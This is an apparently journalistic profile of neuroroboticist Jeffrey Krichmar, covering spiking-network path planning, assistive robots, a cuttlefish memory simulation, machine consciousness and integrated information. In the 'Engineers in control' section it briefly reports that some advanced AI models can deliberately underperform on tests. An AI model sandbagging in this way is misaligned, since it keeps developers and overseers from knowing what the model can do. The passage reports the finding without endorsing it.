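Each neuron represents a place on a grid and connects to the neurons for neighbouring places. The connections have delays instead of weights, with longer delays for ground that is harder to cross. To plan a route, the program makes the neuron at the robot's position fire. This starts a wave of spikes that spreads outwards, more slowly over difficult ground. After firing, a neuron briefly can't fire again, which stops the wave from turning back. When the goal neuron fires, the program traces back which neuron set it off, which neuron set that one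 off, and so on to the start.

Take a grid of six places where the robot can move up, down, left or right. The numbers are the delays for entering each place:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Start | 6 | Goal: 1 |
| Bottom | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The wave reaches bottom left at step 1, bottom middle at step 2, bottom right at step 3 and the goal at step 4. It would have reached the goal at step 7 by the straight route, so the robot takes the detour, although it is twice as long.

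Suppose it now finds an obstacle at bottom middle and measures a cost of 10 there. The planner corrects the delay *D* with a learning rule called E-prop:

new *D* = *D* + 0.5 *e* (*m* − *D*)

where *m* is the measured cost and *e* is a trace that starts at 1 when a neuron fires and shrinks by 4 per cent at each step. Bottom middle fired two steps before the goal, so *e* is about 0.92 and the delay rises from 1 to about 5.1. The detour now costs 8.1 and the straight route still costs 7, so the robot changes its route after one bad experience. On long routes the rule has an odd side effect. If the wave takes 50 steps, *e* has fallen to 0.13 at the starting point, and the robot learns much more slowly about the ground where it set out.

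A smartphone controlled an early six-wheeled outdoor robot. The lab's slides for the robotics conference RSS (2019) showed the robot taking a short cut when its route planning treated all ground equally, and following the road when the planning penalized grass. GPS wasn't accurate enough to keep it on the road, so the team later added a separate road-following program.

Espino, Bain and Krichmar (2024), in *A Rapid Adapting and Continual Learning Spiking Neural Network Path Planning Algorithm*, used a sturdier robot, the Clearpath Jackal, in the hilly park at the centre of the Irvine campus. They laid out a 17-by-17 grid of points 5.1 metres apart. To learn how hard the ground was to cross, the robot measured the current its wheels drew, the share of time its laser detected obstacles within two metres, and the slope. It learned its map in 350 trials over four days, about 12 hours of driving,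 and a person occasionally helped when a bench sat above the laser's view. When the team put an obstacle on the road, the robot's next route went over a hill to avoid it. After one more update, it found a route over flat grass.

The results against other planners are less impressive than they appear in the abstract. On 25 routes in the park, the spiking planner's paths were significantly shorter than those of RRT*, which grows a random tree of possible routes, and met fewer obstacles. Its paths did not differ significantly in length or any cost from those of A*, the standard method for searching a map, though A*'s paths used somewhat less current. Espino and colleagues found a significant advantage over A* only when they simulated 57,086 routes on the learned map, where the spiking planner's average cost was 19.36 and A*'s was 19.55.

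That 1 per cent probably comes mostly from how they set up A*. A* adds the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost, and it provably finds the lowest-cost route if the estimate is never too high. They used straight-line distance as the estimate, which could be too high because a diagonal step is 1.41 grid units long but can cost as little as 1. They conceded that a tailored estimate might close the gap, but argued that every new combination of costs might need its own, while their planner works with any of them. That is a fair practical advantage, but the planner is slower than A* on ordinary computers and can't predict the cost of ground the robot has never crossed.

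### CARLsim and a chip on a mountain trail

The planner might eventually run faster on neuromorphic hardware, chips designed to run brain-like networks at low power. Krichmar explained that the brain runs on about 20 watts and its neurons fire on average only 1 to 10 times a second, so a chip that works only when a spike occurs can save power by staying idle most of the time.

In 2017 Hwu, Krichmar and two colleagues put IBM's TrueNorth, a digital chip whose cores hold 256 neurons each, on a smartphone-based robot. They first drove the robot by hand along steep mountain trails and recorded the video and motor commands. They used these recordings to train a deep convolutional network, the kind engineers use for image recognition. The trained network then ran on the chip, powered by the robot's battery, and steered the robot along a trail. The experiment showed that the chip could control a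 moving machine, but it didn't test a theory of the brain.

For larger brain models, the lab uses CARLsim, an open-source simulator that Krichmar developed with Nikil Dutt, an Irvine computer scientist. The first paper on CARLsim appeared in 2009, and version 6 followed in 2022. The simulator runs spiking networks on graphics processors, which perform the same calculation on thousands of neurons at once. Its usual neuron model comes from Eugene Izhikevich, Krichmar's former colleague in La Jolla, and uses only two short equations.

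### Robots for children

CARL-SJR is a dome-shaped robot designed to be stroked. The 67 trackballs on its surface, like those in old BlackBerry phones, sense the direction of a stroke, and coloured lights respond. Krichmar designed it with the graduate student Ting-Shuo Chou and the engineer Liam Bucci for children with autism or attention disorders, some of whom find people or sudden movements intimidating. The designers hoped it would learn each child's preferences and teach social skills through games such as Simon Says.

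When UC Irvine published *Reaching out* in 2014, the team had a working robot and had begun a pilot study in which children at a campus school met it during free play. Later papers covered how the robot decodes touch and learns which strokes to prefer, and the team received a patent in 2018. None of this shows that the robot improved any child's social skills, and Krichmar's publication list contains no clinical trial of it.

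The second assistive project began in 2017, when Veronica Newhart approached Krichmar. She studied robots that let homebound children attend school by video, but existing models couldn't move on their own or touch anything. Toyota leased the lab a household robot with an arm and provided more than $300,000.

In tests reported in UC Irvine's *The Brain and Robotics*, a remote user needed only a few clicks to send the robot from the second-floor lab, up the lift and to the dean's suite on the fifth floor. In a lab furnished as a classroom and a break room, the robot used Hwu's model of how context guides memory to learn by trial and error where to fetch books and backpacks and where to fetch food and cups. These tests were much simpler than a school day, and the hoped-for uses, such as a sick child raising the robot's hand in class or an adult with limited mobility using it for housework, had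 not yet been achieved. Newhart and the lab published an evaluation of the robot for social interaction and learning in 2023.

### What a cuttlefish remembers

In December 2025 the lab published a study of memory that did not use a robot. Cuttlefish prefer shrimp to crab. In earlier experiments by other researchers, they learned that shrimp would appear at a certain place only after a long delay, and they chose crab or waited for shrimp accordingly. Biologists call this episodic-like memory because the animal combines what, where and when. They call it "episodic-like" rather than "episodic" because a cuttlefish can't report whether it recalls the event.

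In *Episodic-like memory in a simulation of cuttlefish behavior*, Kandimalla, Wong and colleagues reproduced this with a three-dimensional table. Each entry holds the expected value of one thing at one hour in one place. After an encounter with reward *r*, the entry *v* changes by 0.1(*r* − *v*). A shrimp is worth 4, so the first one raises its entry from 0 to 0.4 and the second to 0.76. The simulated animal chooses among its options at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(*v*). With shrimp at its full value of 4, crab at 1 and aimless roaming fixed at 0.5, it would hunt shrimp about 93 per cent of the time.

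In the first experiment, it lived on an 8-by-8 grid for 100 days of three hours each. For the first 50 days, crab and shrimp were always available, and it came to prefer shrimp. For the next 50 days, shrimp appeared only in the third hour, and it learned to take crab after a one-hour delay and shrimp after a three-hour delay. The team ran the simulation 100 times.

The second experiment added a predator that hunted during three of the day's six hours, with a penalty of 8 for getting caught. In one version of the program, the cuttlefish looked up what was worth pursuing at the current hour. It hid when the predator was about and ate mostly shrimp. In another version, the cuttlefish looked up where to go. It ate mostly crab, in a safer area, and was occasionally eaten. Kandimalla and colleagues concluded that the way an animal consults its memory can change its behaviour. But the second cuttlefish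 chose only among places and apparently had no option to hide, so the way it consulted its memory wasn't the only difference.

The study shows that a very simple memory is enough to produce the behaviour. The first table has 384 entries and the second 2,592. As Kandimalla and colleagues acknowledged, the study can't show that cuttlefish have a similar memory. They gave the program a clock, a map and separate slots for what, when and where, which are arguably the hardest parts of the problem. The table also stores averages over many days with no record of any single event, which is more like knowing a bus timetable than remembering a particular bus ride. The researchers listed travel "forward and backward through time" among their results, but they looked up the other hours in the table themselves. Elsewhere in the paper they said the model couldn't yet be credited with mental time travel.

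They proposed recording from the vertical lobe, the cuttlefish's main learning centre, to see whether it indexes memories in a similar way. Another step would be to put the model into CuttleBot, the lab's robot cuttlefish, which would also answer Krichmar's old objection to invented environments.

### Students, collaborators and honours

Some of Krichmar's collaborations have lasted for decades. Nitz, who worked on Darwin X, later helped the Irvine lab model how the brain connects a map-like view with what the eyes see. Giorgio Ascoli, who grew virtual neurons with Krichmar in the 1990s, worked with him on a large spiking model of the mouse hippocampus published in 2022. Students were first authors on much of the Irvine work. Hwu, who completed her doctorate in 2019, led the papers that won both of the lab's outstanding-paper awards. An IEEE journal gave one for the 2018 path planner, and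 a 2020 neural networks conference gave the other for the context model behind the Toyota robot. The Cognitive Anteater Robotics Laboratory calls the second a best-paper award on its website.

Krichmar is a senior member of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, and has directed Irvine's Center for Cognitive Neuroscience and Engineering since 2013. In 2018 UCI Applied Innovation, the university's commercialisation office, nominated him for Entrepreneurial Leader of the Year. He chaired the seventeenth conference on the Simulation of Adaptive Behavior, held in Irvine in 2024. He had presented Darwin VII at the sixth, in Paris in 2000.

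## His views on AI, human control and machine consciousness

Krichmar thinks anyone who wants to build a truly cognitive machine must study the brains and bodies of animals. His main reason is that animals prove intelligence can exist, and nobody has another working model. He made this case in his 2018 article on neurorobotics, where he admitted that discussions of the idea can get heated. In 2022 he and his former student Tiffany Hwu argued it at greater length in an MIT Press book, *Neurorobotics*, and a related article.

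An existence proof shows that one way of making something works but can't rule out other ways, so this is a good reason to study animals but doesn't justify saying "must". Krichmar criticised deep learning more specifically. He agreed that it beat people at certain tasks, but thought that it worked only in limited domains, often needed long and specialised training, and might not manage many of the things people do without thinking.

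### Five features of intelligence

The 2018 article lists five features that an intelligent system needs. Krichmar took the first three from Jeff Hawkins, an inventor of handheld computers who turned to brain theory, and added the last two himself:

1. Learning by rewiring. Animals learn quickly, a little at a time, throughout their lives.
2. Sparse representations. Brains have little energy to spare, so they encode information economically.
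3. Embodiment. Sensing and moving are tied together throughout the system.
4. Value systems, which pick out what matters and trigger a suitable response.
5. Prediction, the use of past experience to do better in future.

He wanted robots that had all five at once and could handle many kinds of tasks over long periods. He also counted himself among the researchers who preach about brain, body and environment but spend most of their time on the brain.

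Krichmar and Hwu (2022), in *Design Principles for Neurorobotics*, gave the body more attention. Their principles fall into three groups: quick reactions that rely on the body, learning and memory, and trade-offs between competing needs. The best example of what a body can do comes from the Segway that played soccer for The Neurosciences Institute. Passes bounced off it before its slow camera and infrared sensors could respond. After much trial and error, the team fastened plastic tubing around it like a hula hoop, at just the right height to trap the ball. (This also makes it harder to credit the simulated brain with those five wins.)

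Krichmar and Hwu also gave figures for walking. For each unit of weight and distance, Honda's humanoid robot Asimo used 3.23 units of energy. A Cornell University robot that let gravity and its swinging legs do much of the work used 0.20, the same as a person. Krichmar and Hwu added that such tricks can't produce the full range of natural behaviour. They free the brain for planning and correcting errors.

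The trade-offs include exploring versus sticking with what works, looking for food versus defending a territory, and social versus solitary life. The example given for the last one mixes up two species of vole. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, while meadow voles generally don't.

They called it an unsolved problem that a robot's value system has no connection to real hunger, pain or fatigue, so its signals lack urgency. Krichmar had told Conduct Science in about 2018 that he was struggling with this problem. Lola Cañamero's group has partly addressed it with a robot whose simulated hormones follow its battery level and internal temperature. Searching for food heats the robot and drains its battery, so it has to balance its needs. But if values require a body with real needs, CARL-1's reward for a green tile was only a rough imitation of the fourth feature.

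### Learning over a lifetime

Krichmar had a chance to act on the first feature in 2018. An ordinary neural network stores everything it has learned in the same set of weights. Training it on a second task changes those weights, and nothing protects what it learned from the first. Researchers call the resulting loss catastrophic forgetting.

HRL Laboratories, a research company in California, led the Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning Architecture (STELLAR) project to address this problem. The project aimed to let machines such as driverless cars adapt to unforeseen situations and add new skills to old ones without human supervision. UC Irvine announced in *Making Artificial Intelligence smarter* (2018) that Krichmar and his colleague Emre Neftci would contribute methods based on biology. DARPA gave the Irvine team $250,069 for two years, with up to $379,495 more if the work met its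 targets. The other partners included James McClelland of Stanford, who had helped develop a leading theory of how brains avoid catastrophic forgetting. In that theory, the hippocampus learns quickly and passes memories to a slower, more permanent store.

Krichmar's 2020 paper with HRL's project leader, Praveen Pilly, and two others illustrates the approach. As Krichmar and Hwu describe it, a Toyota household robot had to guess whether its user wanted to eat, read, work at a computer or greet someone, and then look for a suitable object. Simulated acetylcholine tracked how likely each goal was. When the user's goal suddenly changed, simulated noradrenaline cleared the old guess, and the robot soon settled on the new goal.

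This is a neat way to recover from a surprise, but it involves choosing among four goals that the designers supplied, which is far from learning over a lifetime. Krichmar kept working on the problem, and he lists a 2024 paper with Nick Alonso on a network for continual memory.

### How his claims have aged

Krichmar called current AI "brittle" in September 2018. In 2021 he wrote that poor generalisation still limited AI systems and that they could not yet learn over a lifetime. He and Hwu repeated both criticisms in 2022. These criticisms were reasonable at the time, but advances in AI have since made some of them outdated.

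Krichmar's complaint about generalisation is now the most outdated. He described AI as confined to limited domains, but a single language model can now translate, write software and answer questions about law or medicine without an engineer retraining it for each job. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop held the previous August, credits such models with human or superhuman performance on diverse language tasks.

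Whether the models are "brittle" is harder to judge, because it depends on how much failure one will accept. The same report described them as fragile on many cognitive tasks, where small changes that wouldn't trouble a person can cause errors. That assessment dates from January 2026, though, and AI can change a lot in a few months.

The criticism about continual learning has held up best. Fellous and colleagues noted that using a large language model doesn't update its weights, and wrote that attempts to make such models learn continually damaged what the models had learned before. Developers can get around this by having a model keep written notes and consult them later. Whether that counts as learning depends partly on the definition, but it isn't the rewiring that Krichmar and Hawkins had in mind.

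There is less agreement about whether intelligence needs a body. Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that a body is necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence. Their reasons, which are close to Krichmar's, are that every agreed example of intelligence has a body and that animals show an evolutionary continuity with people. They allow that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, but suggest that "actual" general intelligence may be achieved through a body. This distinction needs more work, because if a disembodied system could pass every test and still count as a simulation, the hypothesis would no longer be about what machines can do.

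Harnad (2025), in *Language writ large*, accepts that language models lack sensorimotor grounding, the capacity that connects people's words to things in the world, and asks instead how they perform so well without it. He suggests that human language, in very large amounts, has constraints of its own that account for some of the models' apparent depth. On this view, a body may matter for meaning even when a machine can produce good answers without one.

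The argument for giving AI a body is much stronger for physical tasks. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023) judged that robots were still far behind animals at controlling their bodies and handling objects, even in simulation. It recommended copying how nervous systems let low-level circuits work partly on their own. That assessment is three years old, but AI's success at written tests doesn't refute it.

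Krichmar's view of this is unknown. No public remarks by him on language models since 2023 have been found, and none of the journal articles he lists for 2023 to 2025 mentions them in its title. He may well have changed his mind about generalisation.

### Engineers in control

The interviewer from Conduct Science also asked how far away the singularity was. The futurist Ray Kurzweil uses this word for the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence, which he expects around 2045. Krichmar said he didn't believe in it. As he understood the original idea, computers would reach the singularity when they could do as much computing as a brain. He thought the two couldn't be compared this way, because brains work differently from computers and depend on their bodies. He also thought the remaining problems would take many years to solve.

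This is a decent objection to forecasts based on counting calculations. It doesn't rule out a machine that overtakes people while working nothing like a brain, and Krichmar didn't discuss that possibility.

He then wondered why anyone would want to build a machine that was smarter than people and got bored with them. Meta has shown interest in building machines smarter than people, and named a laboratory after superintelligence in 2025. Krichmar said engineers controlled what they made and had a duty to make it safe. He wouldn't want to work around a machine that he didn't fully control. His lab built in plenty of safety mechanisms, and he didn't expect that to change. He expected intelligent systems to be useful everyday tools by 2050, with large benefits in health care, assistive technology and the exploration of places people can't easily reach.

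The most advanced models have proved harder to control. Researchers have found that some can deliberately underperform in tests, so developers can't always tell from the results what a model can do.

Krichmar's confidence made sense for the machines he knew. He had chosen every connection among CarlRoomba's 12 neurons, and he could read all their activity and pick the robot up if it misbehaved. He was wrong to extend that confidence to AI in general, but his point about the engineer's duty is, if anything, more important when machines are harder to control.

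### Ten steps in an old notebook

Edelman had studied consciousness for decades without wanting to build a conscious machine. Krichmar can't remember whether Edelman thought it was impossible or just a waste of time. In 2006, Krichmar came back from a conference in Bristol and briefed the institute on research into machine consciousness. At the weekly "Build A Brain" meeting later that day, Edelman announced that it was time to build a conscious artifact and listed ten steps without notes. Krichmar wrote them down as fast as he could, and Izhikevich told him to keep the page.

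The page with Gerald Edelman's plan for a conscious artifact ended up on a bulletin board in Krichmar's office at Irvine. He mentioned it in 2020 on a podcast with the neuroscientists Bernard Baars and David Edelman, in a conversation about conscious machines that also covered energy use and overheating circuits, according to UC Irvine's *The potential of biologically inspired neural modeling with neurorobotics expert, Jeffrey Krichmar* (2020). A listener wrote to ask about the plan. After the pandemic lockdown eased and he could return to his office, Krichmar published the page with his recollections in *Gerald Edelman's Steps Toward a Conscious Artifact* (2021).

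Steps one to three concern the brain. The artifact needs reentry (Edelman's term for two-way signalling between groups of neurons), a value system, and a simulated thalamus and cortex. The thalamus is a relay deep in the brain. Edelman called its constant exchange of signals with the cortex the dynamic core, and thought it was necessary for conscious thought.

Steps four and five add a body and the control of movement. The Darwins mostly had wheels and hard shells, but Edelman now wanted a soft, flexible body that could sense its own position, which he thought would lead to a notion of self. Each time the artifact moved, its brain would keep a copy of the command and check whether the expected sensations followed. He also wanted a model of the basal ganglia, brain structures that help select and order actions, because he regarded sequences of action as a first step towards language. He insisted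 on a sense of touch but was flexible about the other senses.

Step six is generalisation in learning and memory. The institute's models of the hippocampus couldn't apply what they had learned in one task to another. Krichmar called them brittle, so the criticism he made of AI also applied to his own robots.

In steps seven to nine, the artifact has to communicate, think and use language. It might begin by reporting its state and intentions to another brain-based device, and doing so would show some self-awareness. Krichmar speculates that self-awareness may not be observable in an isolated machine. For language, Edelman wanted the machine to report accurately on an inner life connected with its body and its sense of self, a much higher standard than passing for a person in conversation.

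Step ten is kindergarten, where the machine would have to learn from a teacher and build up its own experiences, because nobody could load all this into it at the start.

Krichmar is frank about how much he has forgotten. The date on the page looks like 3 January, but he thinks the meeting took place after the Bristol conference in April and blames his handwriting. He can only guess that "thought" meant imagination and mental simulation. He isn't sure what "minimum neurons necessary" referred to, and he has forgotten the joke that went with one of the notes in the margin. The headings are good evidence of what Edelman proposed, but the explanations are what Krichmar, a former colleague, reconstructed 15 years later with help from Edelman's books.

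Krichmar nevertheless "strongly" believes that this is the correct roadmap to machine consciousness. He thought in 2021 that nobody had adequately dealt with any of the ten steps, let alone combined them, and that each could fill a career. He has spent much of his own career on value systems. After he left La Jolla, Edelman's group worked on the artifact and made progress on learning sequences and mental imagery, including a robot that performed a mental rotation task.

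UC Irvine's *Unlocking consciousness in machines* (2024), a notice for a magazine piece about the lab, promises machines with "a form of consciousness akin to our own". It credits this to a groundbreaking paper by Krichmar's laboratory, presumably the one about the notebook page, but a page of meeting notes is weak support for such a large claim.

Krichmar had been far more guarded with Conduct Science a few years before. He suggested that consciousness might have something to do with thinking about past, present and future, but said that was about as far as he would go. He tried to avoid the subject because he couldn't see how to convince anyone that a robot was conscious. People assume that other people are conscious because they are similar to themselves and behave as expected. A robot is different from the start, and an artificial system can fool an observer.

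The roadmap doesn't remove this difficulty, because its test is an accurate report and someone still has to decide whether the report is accurate. A language model can describe feelings fluently because it has learned from people who had them, so Edelman's demand for more than conversation seems wise. But adding a soft body and a kindergarten wouldn't let an observer check what, if anything, the machine felt. Krichmar doesn't contradict himself by believing that the plan would work while having no idea how to prove that it had worked.

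### Does consciousness need a brain?

Many philosophers would deny that the first five steps are necessary. Functionalists hold that a mental state depends on what a system does, whatever it is made of. If they are right, very different physical systems could have the same kind of mind, and copying the thalamus would be one option among many.

*Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (Farisco, Evers and Changeux, 2024) describes a reply from the philosopher Rosa Cao. She argues that a simple function is easy to reproduce in different materials, but a complex function whose parts all depend on one another may strictly constrain the underlying structure, down to fine details. Something that did everything a conscious brain does might then have to be built much like one.

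It is still unclear how fine those details are, and Cao's reply doesn't show that a machine needs a thalamus in particular. Farisco and colleagues take a more modest position than Krichmar. They recommend the brain as a benchmark because its mechanisms are the best-established place to start, but they accept that a different kind of consciousness might arise without them. Their position keeps most of the practical value of Edelman's plan without claiming that there is only one correct route.

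Giulio Tononi, who had written a book on consciousness with Edelman, developed integrated information theory, which is stricter about physical structure. It identifies consciousness with the information that a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. A network whose signals run only forwards generates no such information, so the theory, like Edelman's, requires feedback loops. It also implies that a digital simulation of a brain can't be conscious, although a neuromorphic machine with physical neuron-like parts might be. If that is right, someone could complete all ten steps in software on ordinary computers, like those that ran the Darwins' brains, without creating a conscious machine.

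### Measuring integration in simple vehicles

The theory has a number for integration, Φ (phi). In outline, researchers work out how a network's present state constrains its next one. They then cut connections between its parts and measure how much of this constraint disappears:

Φ = min *D*(*p*, *p*ᶜ)

Here *p* describes the changes of state in the whole network, *p*ᶜ describes them after a cut *c*, and *D* is the difference between the two. The minimum is over all possible cuts. If two neurons each copy the other, every way of separating them makes a difference, so their Φ is above zero. It would be zero if each neuron copied only itself, because separating them would then change nothing.

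Pae and Krichmar (2025) applied this to simulated robots in *Integrated Information in Genetically Evolved Braitenberg Vehicles*. The vehicles come from a book of thought experiments by the neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg, and each has two light sensors and two motors. If each sensor speeds up the motor on its own side, the vehicle turns away from a light, which Braitenberg called fear. If each sensor speeds up the motor on the opposite side, the vehicle turns towards the light and speeds up, which he called aggression. Two more types, the lover and the explorer, slow down in the light.

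Hongju Pae and Krichmar put four fully connected neurons between the sensors and the motors. They started with 100 random networks, scored each by how closely its path matched an ideal vehicle's, then combined and mutated the better ones for 1,000 generations. They did this five times for each of the four types and measured Φ in the four middle neurons of the best 25 networks at several stages.

Driving improved and Φ fell in all four types. Pae and Krichmar hadn't expected this. They compared it to how an animal's planned behaviour turns into habit as it masters a task.

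This result is the opposite of what Tononi and Koch (2014) reported in *Consciousness*. They cited simulated creatures that evolved in mazes for 60,000 generations, with better-adapted creatures having higher Φ. The tasks may explain the difference. Some of these earlier experiments required the creature to combine its current input with memory, whereas Braitenberg's vehicles only have to react. Pae and Krichmar's ideal vehicle has no middle neurons, so evolution was steering their networks towards behaviour that didn't require four interconnected neurons.

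The measurement is also rough. They classed each neuron as on or off at every moment and counted the changes between the 16 possible states while the vehicle drove. Some states never occurred, so they had to assume what would have followed them. A vehicle that has settled into a routine may visit fewer states, which could have affected the measured Φ in addition to any real change in the wiring.

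Two of the evolved "aggressive" vehicles bear on Krichmar's old question about proof. Both came from late generations and drove towards the light as they should, but one had a Φ of 1.45 and the other had a Φ of zero.
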